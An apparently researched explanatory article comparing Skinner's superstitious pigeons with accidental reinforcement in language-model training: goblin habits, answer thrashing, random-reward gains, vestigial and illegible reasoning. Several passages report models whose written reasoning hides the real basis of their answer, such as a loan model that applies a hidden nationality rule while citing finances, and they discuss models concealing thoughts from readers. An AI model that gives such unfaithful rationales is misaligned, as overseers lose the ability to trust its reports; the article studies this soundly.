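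OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then spread the habit further. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given, and this made goblins even more likely. Each round of Skinner's feedback loop requires another delivery of food, but a model can pick up a habit from examples without further reward for it.

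A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation. The released GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which fits the proposed loop. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI identified the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. Retraining the model without the goblin examples could show how much they contributed.

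OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The company also removed the reward that favored such mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. The instruction did not remove what the model had learned, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction if they want the goblins back.

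Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways to prevent such habits during training. One lowers the reward more the more strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait. Another adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, so the model learns to produce it when asked instead of adopting it everywhere. Both greatly reduced the planted habits. Removing the unwanted words from the training data worked less reliably for diffuse traits, such as cheerfulness, than for mentions of goblins, which are easy to find.

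The Nerdy instructions asked for playfulness but apparently not for goblins, so the model may not have learned to associate goblins with them. This may be why the instructions did not limit the spread as those added requests did.

### Answer thrashing

Another strange habit has a clearer cause, because the developer knows exactly what was wrong with the reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps switching between two answers to a problem. In one training transcript, it calculates that the area of a triangle is 24 square centimeters but repeatedly gives the answer as 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects itself several times and suggests that a demon has possessed it. In its final response, it calculates 24 again but answers 48.

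The correct answer is 24, but the answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems with incorrect keys.

The model's internal activity suggests that it had memorized the wrong answer. Anthropic traced the 48 to an internal feature, or pattern of activity, that promotes that number. The feature was active while the model was processing the problem, before it had calculated anything. A separate tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the problem as a classic one whose standard answer is 48. The model had apparently learned in training both to work out the area correctly and to answer 48 when it recognized this problem.

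The number 48 is a case of biased reward. The answer key consistently rewarded it, so the model learned to give the answer that earned the reward, even though it was wrong for the triangle. Luck may have played a small part at the start, since the model had to produce 48 before training could strengthen it.

The bias was also much narrower than the one behind the goblins, because the wrong answer key rewarded only one answer to one problem, while a mention of goblins can fit into almost any conversation. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary use during its pilot tests and does not expect it to be common outside training.

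Anthropic also found that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing. It estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, so this figure does not measure how often thrashing occurred.

The switching back and forth is a better candidate for accidental reinforcement than the wrong answer. Training rewarded 48 directly, but an update based on the final answer could also strengthen the reasoning before it, including the outbursts and reversals. The thrashing would then be reinforced without having helped earn the reward, like a dog's spin before it sits. Anthropic does not report whether thrashing became more common during training, or whether transcripts containing it earned more reward than others. Without that evidence,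 the conflict between a memorized answer and a correct calculation is enough to explain the thrashing.

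## Language models trained on random rewards

In the goblin and wrong-answer-key cases, the rewards depended on what the model wrote. Researchers have also trained language models on rewards assigned purely at random, which are the closest equivalent to the food Skinner delivered by clock. Any habit a model develops under random rewards must come from luck, its existing tendencies or the training method.

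In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points after training on random rewards. Rewarding the same model only for correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Researchers have since disagreed about why random rewards worked so well and how often they do.

### One group of four answers

The training method was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It turns each reward into an "advantage":

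advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards vary. A positive advantage makes every token in the answer more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, and a coin flip decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0.

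| Answer | Correct? | Coin-flip reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | No | 1 | +1.73 |
| D | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. This update makes the only wrong answer more likely and the three correct ones less likely. But the opposite flips are just as likely, and they would reverse every advantage in the table. If all four coins land the same way, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. So on average, the flips don't push the model toward or away from correct answers.

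Random rewards don't favor correct answers on average, even when most of the model's answers are correct. As Shao and colleagues point out, most of the penalized answers are then correct too. Single updates still change the model, as in the two-action box, so its habits can drift.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model, using a rule from PPO called clipping. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and the program made eight updates from each batch. During these updates, it compared each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once a token's probability had risen by more than 20 percent, a positive advantage could no longer raise it, and once it had fallen by more than 20 percent, a negative advantage could no longer lower it.

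### Higher scores from coin flips

The model that improved was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba built for mathematics. It started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Shao and colleagues trained copies of it with several kinds of reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
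| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Only the coin-flip reward was independent of what the model wrote. The model could have learned something even from being rewarded for matching wrong answers, because many of them were close to the right ones and it had to state an answer clearly to match them.

Random rewards with a probability of 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent also eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.1 percent, only about one answer in each batch of 1,024 gets a reward, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies such rare rewards. In a group of 16 answers, a single rewarded answer gets an advantage of 3.87.

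Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training on random rewards, 65 percent of its answers contained code, although the model could not run the code and wrote the supposed output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. During training, the share with code rose as high as 95.6 percent.

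If the model had only used code more often, and the accuracy of its code and word answers had stayed the same, its score would have risen to about 59.5 percent, an increase roughly half as large as the reported gain. This estimate is crude because the problems the model first answered in words may have been harder or easier than the others.

An experiment without any training gives better evidence that code helped. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

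Code explains only part of the improvement. In another test, answers containing Python earned no reward. Rewarding the requested format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as repeating less.

Random rewards barely improved the Llama and OLMo models tested, or made them worse. Rewards without information about correctness have failed in other experiments too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes an experiment that reversed the reward for some of the questions, so that wrong answers earned it. With the reward reversed for 40 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500. With it reversed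 for half of them, the reward no longer favored correct answers overall, and the model did not learn.

### Whether clipping explains the gains

Without clipping, coin-flip rewards do not push the model in any direction on average. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping pushes it toward what it already tends to write.

If a token has a probability of 0.85, a 20 percent rise would bring it to 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies. The lower limit, 0.68, can still apply. If earlier updates from the same batch have pushed the token's probability below 0.68, clipping blocks updates that would lower it further but not updates that would raise it, so on average the updates push it back up.

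A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and a small change can take it past either. Above 0.024, clipping blocks further rewards but not penalties, so on average, updates push the token's probability back down. Even when the rewards are random, clipping therefore limits how far common tokens fall and rare tokens rise, so a model that usually writes code would come to write it more often.

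In experiments by Shao and colleagues, accuracy and the use of code both rose with clipping, but neither rose reliably without it. However, two of their three ways of avoiding clipping changed the batch sizes so that the model received only an eighth as many updates, and it might have changed less for that reason alone. The third way was to delete the clipping rule. Results then varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high scores.

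The 2025 paper presented this explanation as a conjecture. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues state it more firmly and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to be the cause. When they trained the same Qwen model with rewards set by coin flips, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

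That ratio alone does not rule out the correction from clipping. The larger part of each update points in a random direction, so much of it cancels out, and its total over n updates grows in proportion to the square root of n. The total from a push in a constant direction grows in proportion to n, so a constant push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17² = 289 updates. However, the true ratio may be much higher than 17, and the correction from clipping may not always point the same way.

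Chen and colleagues' repeated runs are stronger evidence. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The model's word choices became more predictable during training with clipping and less predictable without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. Concentrating on the responses it was already most likely to give therefore can't be the only way the model improved.

They found that clipping mainly kept training stable. They also trained a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became enormous and its performance collapsed.

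Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers in a group extra credit, and coin flips take some of it away. If c of 16 answers are correct, the average loss is:

c × (16 − c) / 16

The loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They add that as a model gets stronger, less of this loss comes from cases where the flips favor wrong answers. This helps explain why training was smoother for models that started with high scores.

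It does not explain why those models improved. The formula gives the same loss of 1.75 for a weak model with only two correct answers. More importantly, the average loss equals all the extra credit that accurate rewards would have given, so coin flips give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is.

### Memorized test problems

The gains might also depend on the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included web pages containing the MATH-500 problems and their solutions. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. Neither model completed any problem word for word on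 LiveMathBench, a newer set.

Comparing this test with Shao and colleagues' results on other benchmarks supports the suspicion:

| Test | Problems Qwen completed exactly | Gain without correctness rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 (coin flips) |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 (coin flips) |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | −0.4 to 4.5 (range across other rewards) |

The two AIME tests are the most useful pair to compare, because they come from the same competition in consecutive years and Qwen could not have seen the 2025 problems. Each has only 30 problems, so the difference between their results is uncertain.

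Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Each was an expression with fractions, squares and cubes that took five or ten steps to calculate. Qwen improved steadily when they rewarded it for getting close to the right value. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversing the reward made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers, and their account relies on the clipping explanation. Contamination would explain why correct answers were already probable, and clipping would explain how random rewards made them even more probable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that rewards unrelated to good reasoning switch Qwen2.5 from working problems out to recalling stored answers.

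However, the failure on the new arithmetic test does not show that every gain on MATH-500 came from memory, because the two tests also contain different kinds of problems. Writing code that can't run may help a model organize a word problem, but it is little help with a ten-step decimal calculation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen could still solve familiar benchmark problems after they changed the numbers, which it could not have done by recalling memorized answers. When they rewrote the story around a problem, the model stopped using code. It may have memorized a way of handling certain kinds of problems as well as particular answers.

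Part of the gain may also come from formatting. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, made the untrained Qwen model perform much worse. Much of its apparent improvement after training only restored the score it could already reach without the template.

Chen and colleagues offer their Llama model as evidence against contamination, since its score also rose with random rewards. But they acknowledge that both the Llama model it came from and its teacher model show signs of exposure to MATH-500. Their better evidence is a smaller Qwen mathematics model, which gained less. It may also have been exposed to the test, and if so, exposure alone was not enough to produce a larger gain.

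### Identical answers and identical coin flips

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) later separated the effect of the learner from that of the rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They avoided the problem of memorized answers by testing it on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with groups of four answers and 500 updates per run.

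The experiment used two copies of the model. One came from the end of general training, which was mostly on web text. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a more selective mixture of data that included similar mathematics problems. Each copy wrote a set of answers, and each then trained separately on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination of copy and set. Within a set, both copies received the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards.

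| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more on average from either set of answers. The two learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference. Some difference between the learners must have contributed to it.

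The best scores are a misleading guide to the typical result. When the later copy learned from the earlier copy's answers, its mean final score was 18 percent, but nearly the whole gain came from one run that reached 80 percent. The other 15 runs averaged about 13.9 percent, almost exactly where they started. When the later copy learned from its own answers, the improvement was spread more widely across runs, and the 15 runs below the best still averaged about 25 percent.

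Luck had an even larger effect when the model wrote new answers throughout training. Eight runs from the later copy ended at 2.5, 5, 16, 17.5, 59, 67.5, 77 and 77.5 percent, for a mean gain of 26.8 points. This was the largest mean gain among 12 copies from that stage of training. Four of the 12 got worse on average, the worst by 11.8 points. Across all 96 runs, the average score rose only from 18.5 to 22.2 percent. Fifteen runs finished at 50 percent or higher, and the other 81 averaged about 13 percent, below where they had started.

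None of the 200 runs that started from earlier copies of the model finished at 50 percent or higher with random rewards. But runs from the last of those copies gained 79.5 points on average when correct answers earned the reward. The model could therefore learn the task from accurate rewards well before random rewards could produce large gains.

Clipping was not necessary for the improvement. In a separate set of 55 runs, no token reached the clipping limits, but some of the runs with random rewards still improved. In the main experiments, only about 0.24 percent of updates involved a token outside the limits. Memorized answers are also unlikely to explain the improvement, because the problems were new, although the later copies had practiced similar ones.

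Lenient scoring may account for part of the gains. The instructions asked for the answer on its own line after a special marker, but the main scoring method also accepted answers in other forms. Under strict scoring, all 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50 percent and 11 scored zero, so random rewards had not taught the model to follow the instructions.

The looser scoring could also miss correct answers, because some untrained models solved the problem and then started another one, and the scoring program sometimes took a number from this extra text. For one copy of the newer OLMo-3, cutting off the extra text raised the starting score from 15.5 to 53 percent. Some training runs may therefore have taught a model to stop in a better place rather than to calculate better. Scoring the trained models' answers with the same cutoff would show how much of the gain remains.

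### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with nonsense. They took a copy of OLMo-2 that scored 20.5 percent before this training and trained it with coin-flip rewards on several kinds of prompt. One kind put the usual instruction to solve a math problem before a string of random tokens, and another was entirely random. The test always used real problems.

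| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real math questions with instruction | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Random tokens with instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The instruction made both large gains and large losses possible, even with no question to answer. On average, the runs with the instruction ended below the starting score. Without the instruction, the score hardly changed in any run, although training still altered the model's weights.

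One plausible reason is that the instruction leads the model to write parts of a mathematical solution, such as steps, numbers and a final answer line. Random rewards can then strengthen or weaken those parts, and the changes carry over to real problems. With a completely random prompt, the model probably writes something unrelated to mathematics, so changing those responses has little effect on its test score.

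Mao and colleagues treat the best runs as a sign of what a model could learn with further training, and a single high score can be informative for that purpose. But finding the best run requires an answer key, even if the training did not. Someone without a way to test the results would be about as likely to pick a run in which the model got worse as one in which it improved.

### How the results compare with the pigeons

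Existing tendencies shaped the outcome in both the pigeons and the models. Most pigeons' rituals grew out of feeding movements they shared. Similarly, Qwen already wrote code in most of its answers, and random rewards did not produce this habit in models that lacked it. The surroundings also mattered. Moving the hopper to the floor changed what some pigeons did between meals, and removing the instruction from the prompt almost eliminated OLMo's response to training.

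Chance may have played a larger role in the OLMo runs than in the pigeon experiments. Runs that started from the same copy of the model, with the same questions, ended anywhere from 2.5 to 77.5 percent. They differed only in random events during training, including which answers the model wrote and which of those answers the coin flips rewarded.

But a test score doesn't show which habits a run strengthened. Two runs could reach the same score through different habits, or different scores after strengthening the same habit to different degrees. To test for accidental reinforcement more directly, researchers could train pairs of identical copies on the same answers with opposite coin flips. If the flips determine which habits grow, a habit that becomes more common in one copy should tend to become less common in the other. If clipping or another part of the method favors existing habits, the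 same habits should become more common in both copies.

The comparison with the clock is also imperfect. A clock that feeds a pigeon regardless of its behavior resembles a program that rewards every answer, which would change nothing under GRPO. Rewarding answers by coin flip also makes the unrewarded ones less probable, whereas Skinner's birds were not penalized for what they did between meals.

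Random rewards can serve as a control, much as yoked animals do in conditioning experiments. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include this control and test several families of models. If a new training method improves Qwen no more than random rewards do, its reward may not be the cause of the improvement.

The comparison with superstition is weakest when the strengthened habit is useful. Because coin flips decided the rewards, writing code did not affect Qwen's chance of a reward, and the habit's growth resembles that of a pigeon's ritual. But code made Qwen's answers more accurate on a separate test, while a pigeon's hopping brought it no measured benefit. The benefit of code came from Qwen's earlier training, and the same habit was harmful in a version of OLMo-2 with extra training in following instructions. That model wrote code in 98 percent of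 its answers, and those answers were correct 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers in words.

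## Language models that keep useless reasoning and tool calls

In ordinary training, a language model is rewarded for reaching the right answer, but the reward applies to everything it wrote on the way there. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some also call tools such as a search engine. A useless sentence or a needless search can therefore be reinforced when the answer is correct.

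### One reward for every word

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit if the only reward comes at the end. In its simplest form, that credit is the answer's reward minus the group's average. Nothing in this formula depends on where a token stands or what it contributed, so an empty opening phrase gets as much credit as the decisive step. (Equal credit doesn't mean equal change, because a word that was already nearly certain can't become much more likely.)

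Whether training reinforces a useless phrase depends on which answers contain it. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, and two are correct. Answers A and B contain the phrase "Let me think carefully", but answer C does not. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 2/3. Each answer's credit is its reward minus this average, which is 1/3 for a correct answer and −2/3 for the wrong one. The phrase gets the combined credit of A and B, which is 2/3 if both are correct and −1/3 if one is wrong.

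| Wrong answer | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C | Total for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | +1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | +2/3 |

If the phrase has nothing to do with correctness, the three rows are equally likely and the phrase gains nothing on average. But suppose the model tends to write the phrase just before setting up an equation, and the equation leads to the right answer. The answer without the phrase might then be the incorrect one in half of the groups instead of a third. The phrase would gain 1/6 per group on average, although it doesn't help the model reach the right answer.

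Over 100 such groups, luck alone would typically give the phrase a total of about 5, positive or negative, while the association would add about 17. More training therefore averages out the luck but not the misplaced credit. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the same noise at the level of individual tokens, where the credit for a token with little influence on the answer mostly reflects the effects of the other tokens.

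The credits in a group always add up to zero, so a phrase that appears in all three answers has no net gain or loss. When all the answers are correct, every credit is zero and nothing changes. Training therefore doesn't remove a useless phrase that has spread to every answer, just as rewarding a dog for sitting doesn't remove a spin that it always does first.

### Reasoning as a leftover of training

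In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) proposes that much of what models write before answering is a leftover of this kind. Early in training, some reasoning may happen to accompany correct answers, so training strengthens it. Later, the model may learn to find the answer without writing anything down. The reasoning then no longer makes a correct answer more likely, but nothing removes it. Biddulph compares it to a vestigial organ, which remains in a species after losing its use.

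In the main example, *Do models say what they learn*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a medium-sized chat model, to recommend whether to approve loans. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The reward followed a hidden rule that every Canadian should be approved and every American rejected. The model had to write its reasoning before its recommendation.

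The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason, but wrote about finances, which it judged differently depending on the applicant. When a 65-year-old Canadian administrator's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model dismissed the deficit as minor, but it treated the same deficit as a serious risk and recommended rejection for an otherwise identical American.

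Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar recommendations without reasoning first. Arditi tested this by making each response begin with the recommendation. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5 to 73.6 percent with the original instructions, and was 81.3 percent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. If the test contained equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

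Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, since the model had never practiced answering immediately. The format had some effect, because changing the instructions alone recovered almost 8 points. But the remaining 18 points could also come from applications in which the model needed its written reasoning. Arditi could separate these explanations by training the model to answer immediately. If agreement returned to 99.5 percent in far fewer than 150 steps, the format was probably the cause.

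An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the reasoning did affect the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality and changed the nationality in the application, but kept the reasoning as it was. The change reversed the recommendation the rule required in every case, yet about 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same because the model was mostly following its own text. When the model could add more reasoning before answering, 75 percent stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue from there, only about 37 percent did.

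A commenter on the experiment suggested that the model reaches a decision early and then uses the text as a record of it. The text often ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, and copying that verdict is easier than finding one word in the application again. This would explain the results of both tests, because a model can rely on a record when it has one and still perform fairly well without it. If so, the discussion of deficits and retirement doesn't explain the decision, but it has some use as a record of it.

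Other loan rules provide some evidence of how such reasoning gains credit. For each rule, Arditi and colleagues measured whether the untrained model was more often right when its reasoning used the relevant attribute. If so, training tended to make the model mention that attribute more often, and if not, less often. One rule, which approved only people who spent more than they earned, illustrates why. An untrained model that discusses income will usually recommend solvent applicants, which is wrong under this rule. Reasoning that plays down income, or focuses on a master's degree instead, accompanies more correct answers and is wrongly credited for them. The changes were modest, and the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

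A commenter on Biddulph's post guessed that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalized long answers, rewarded only outcomes and used familiar inputs. Biddulph agreed that this would probably work, but warned that it might encourage models to pack hidden meanings into fewer words. In the loan task, this training would probably also leave no reasoning to read.

In the three-answer example, the penalty for including the phrase would have to reach a quarter of the reward for a correct answer to cancel the phrase's association with correct answers. Once every answer is correct, even a tiny penalty favors leaving the phrase out, as long as the model still sometimes does so. But a general penalty also discourages useful text, so *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how important each reasoning step is and penalizes the unimportant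 ones.

Useless reasoning can also shrink as training goes on. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model learned to produce a final answer when given several candidate solutions. Its reasoning quickly shrank, often to just the placeholder text from its instructions. A version trained without reasoning did only slightly worse.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

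In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test much more broadly whether models need the reasoning they write.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer it reached after the full reasoning. They compare each of these probabilities with the one after the full reasoning, using a standard measure of difference called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the results. Suppose the final answer has a probability of 10 percent throughout the first half of the reasoning and 90 percent from then on. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27.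 If the probability was 90 percent all along, CIR is zero.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues trained models with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Their main results are for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in which CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 also scored low on many tasks, though SR generally rose in the largest Qwen model.

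They then trained the 3-billion-parameter model again, without any reasoning. This is a better test than making a trained model answer at once, because the model can get used to answering directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

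Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where accuracy went from 11 to 56 percent and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51. Training on outcomes can therefore make reasoning matter more, particularly when the model can't succeed without it.

Tasks that began with low scores rarely improved, which suggests that the reward mostly reinforced whatever kind of reasoning the model already produced. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first had a model imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini. After the model imitated 64 examples, its CIR rose to about 0.4 during later training, whereas without examples it fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. Accuracy leveled off at about 30 percent without examples and finished between roughly 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets of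 examples. Good reasoning evidently could help on these tasks, but the model had not found it on its own.

These results fit Biddulph's view that outcome rewards don't make reasoning efficient, but they give less support to the idea that rewards build up elaborate useless habits. In the smallest Qwen model, reasoning with low CIR was usually short, and on one logic puzzle the Llama model's reasoning ended up as only the placeholder "reasoning process here". On tasks like these, the useless text looks more like a remnant of the required format than a habit that grew during training.

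Longer reasoning in larger models also contains steps that hardly affect the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a reasoning step and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. They averaged the effect with the earlier steps intact and the effect with those steps altered too. On the MATH problems, at least 30 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, had almost no effect. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60 percent.

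Some of these steps might be sensible precautions, since checking a correct calculation rarely changes the answer. The test with altered earlier steps partly addresses this, because a check should change the answer when there is a mistake to find. In one example, the model wrote a correct check after an altered calculation and then ignored it. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to imitate 300 of the shortened solutions, its reasoning on MATH problems fell from 732 to 488 tokens with no loss of accuracy. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning put the unnecessary steps there, since people also write redundant steps and models learn from human text.

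Reasoning can also help when its apparent meaning is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam et al. (2026) trained small models from scratch on problems with worked solutions. Some models were given correct reasoning steps, and others were given steps unrelated to the problem. The two groups performed about equally well. Later training with GRPO improved the models' answers but not the validity of their steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests one way to understand such results: each token a model writes becomes input for its next computation, so the text can carry information that its English meaning doesn't convey. A passage that looks pointless to a reader may therefore still help the model.

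### Strange and illegible reasoning

Some models' reasoning stops resembling ordinary language. In published excerpts, OpenAI's o3 repeats words such as "illusion", "overshadow" and "disclaim" ten or more times in a row. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, including accidental reinforcement. If a model happens to repeat a word in a successful answer, training strengthens the repetition along with the good reasoning before it. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game, and calls the result a "spandrel", a term from evolutionary biology for a by-product without a function of its own.

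Under two of the other explanations, the strange words are useful. They might form a more compact private language, or a long run of filler might help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought. Removing the words should hurt performance a lot if they are a language, somewhat if they interrupt repetition, and little or not at all if they are spandrels. Filler that interrupts repetition should also appear in large blocks.

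A fourth explanation, that models are hiding their thoughts from human readers, fits the word counts poorly. The word "marinade" is about 8,300 times as common in o3's reasoning on ordinary science puzzles as in human writing. It is about 6,900 times as common in o3's reasoning on puzzles about its own conduct, where o3 would have more reason to hide something.

Developers at Meta have reported something close to accidental reinforcement. In a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, they write that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in training, but can increase later when some successful attempts happen to contain it. It is unclear from the passage whether the gibberish helped those attempts succeed.

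Jozdien, a pseudonymous researcher who studied illegible reasoning in 2025, thinks the strange text is left over from training but still somewhat useful to models. On this view, removing it would make performance slightly worse. Jozdien adds that the results of removing it would be hard to interpret, because a model without its usual words is also working with unfamiliar input, as the loan model was. DeepSeek's R1 model provides some indirect support for the view. R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, and rewarding it for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance. But adding any second goal to training can reduce performance on the first.

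Part of Jozdien's evidence turned out to have a simpler cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated an experiment in which R1 answered 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and another model scored how illegible its reasoning was. The only deliberate change was running R1 on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and no response scored above 5, whereas in the original paper 29 percent scored above 7.

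R1 also made fewer mistakes on the new servers. On the questions that had produced the most illegible reasoning, the share of wrong answers fell from 78 to 48 percent. Much of the gibberish had apparently come from a faulty installation rather than from a habit learned in training. Jozdien accepted that the faulty installation had contaminated the results, but pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if legible reasoning helps more.

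The case of o3 is different because its odd vocabulary is distinctive and appears across many tasks. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph compares this vocabulary to the drift of a human language and doubts that it is more efficient than English, because an efficient language probably wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row. Vocabulary can drift without accidental reward for any particular word, as long as writing normally isn't rewarded. Outside researchers can't tell drift from accidental reinforcement without access to o3's training, because they would need to know whether the odd words first spread through answers that earned more reward than other answers to the same question.

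### Searches set off by a tag

Needless tool calls are easier to study than needless words because researchers can count them. *TACO* (2026) explains that GRPO reinforces a tool call whenever the final answer is correct, whether or not the call contributed. Good reasoning also loses credit when a later tool call spoils the answer.

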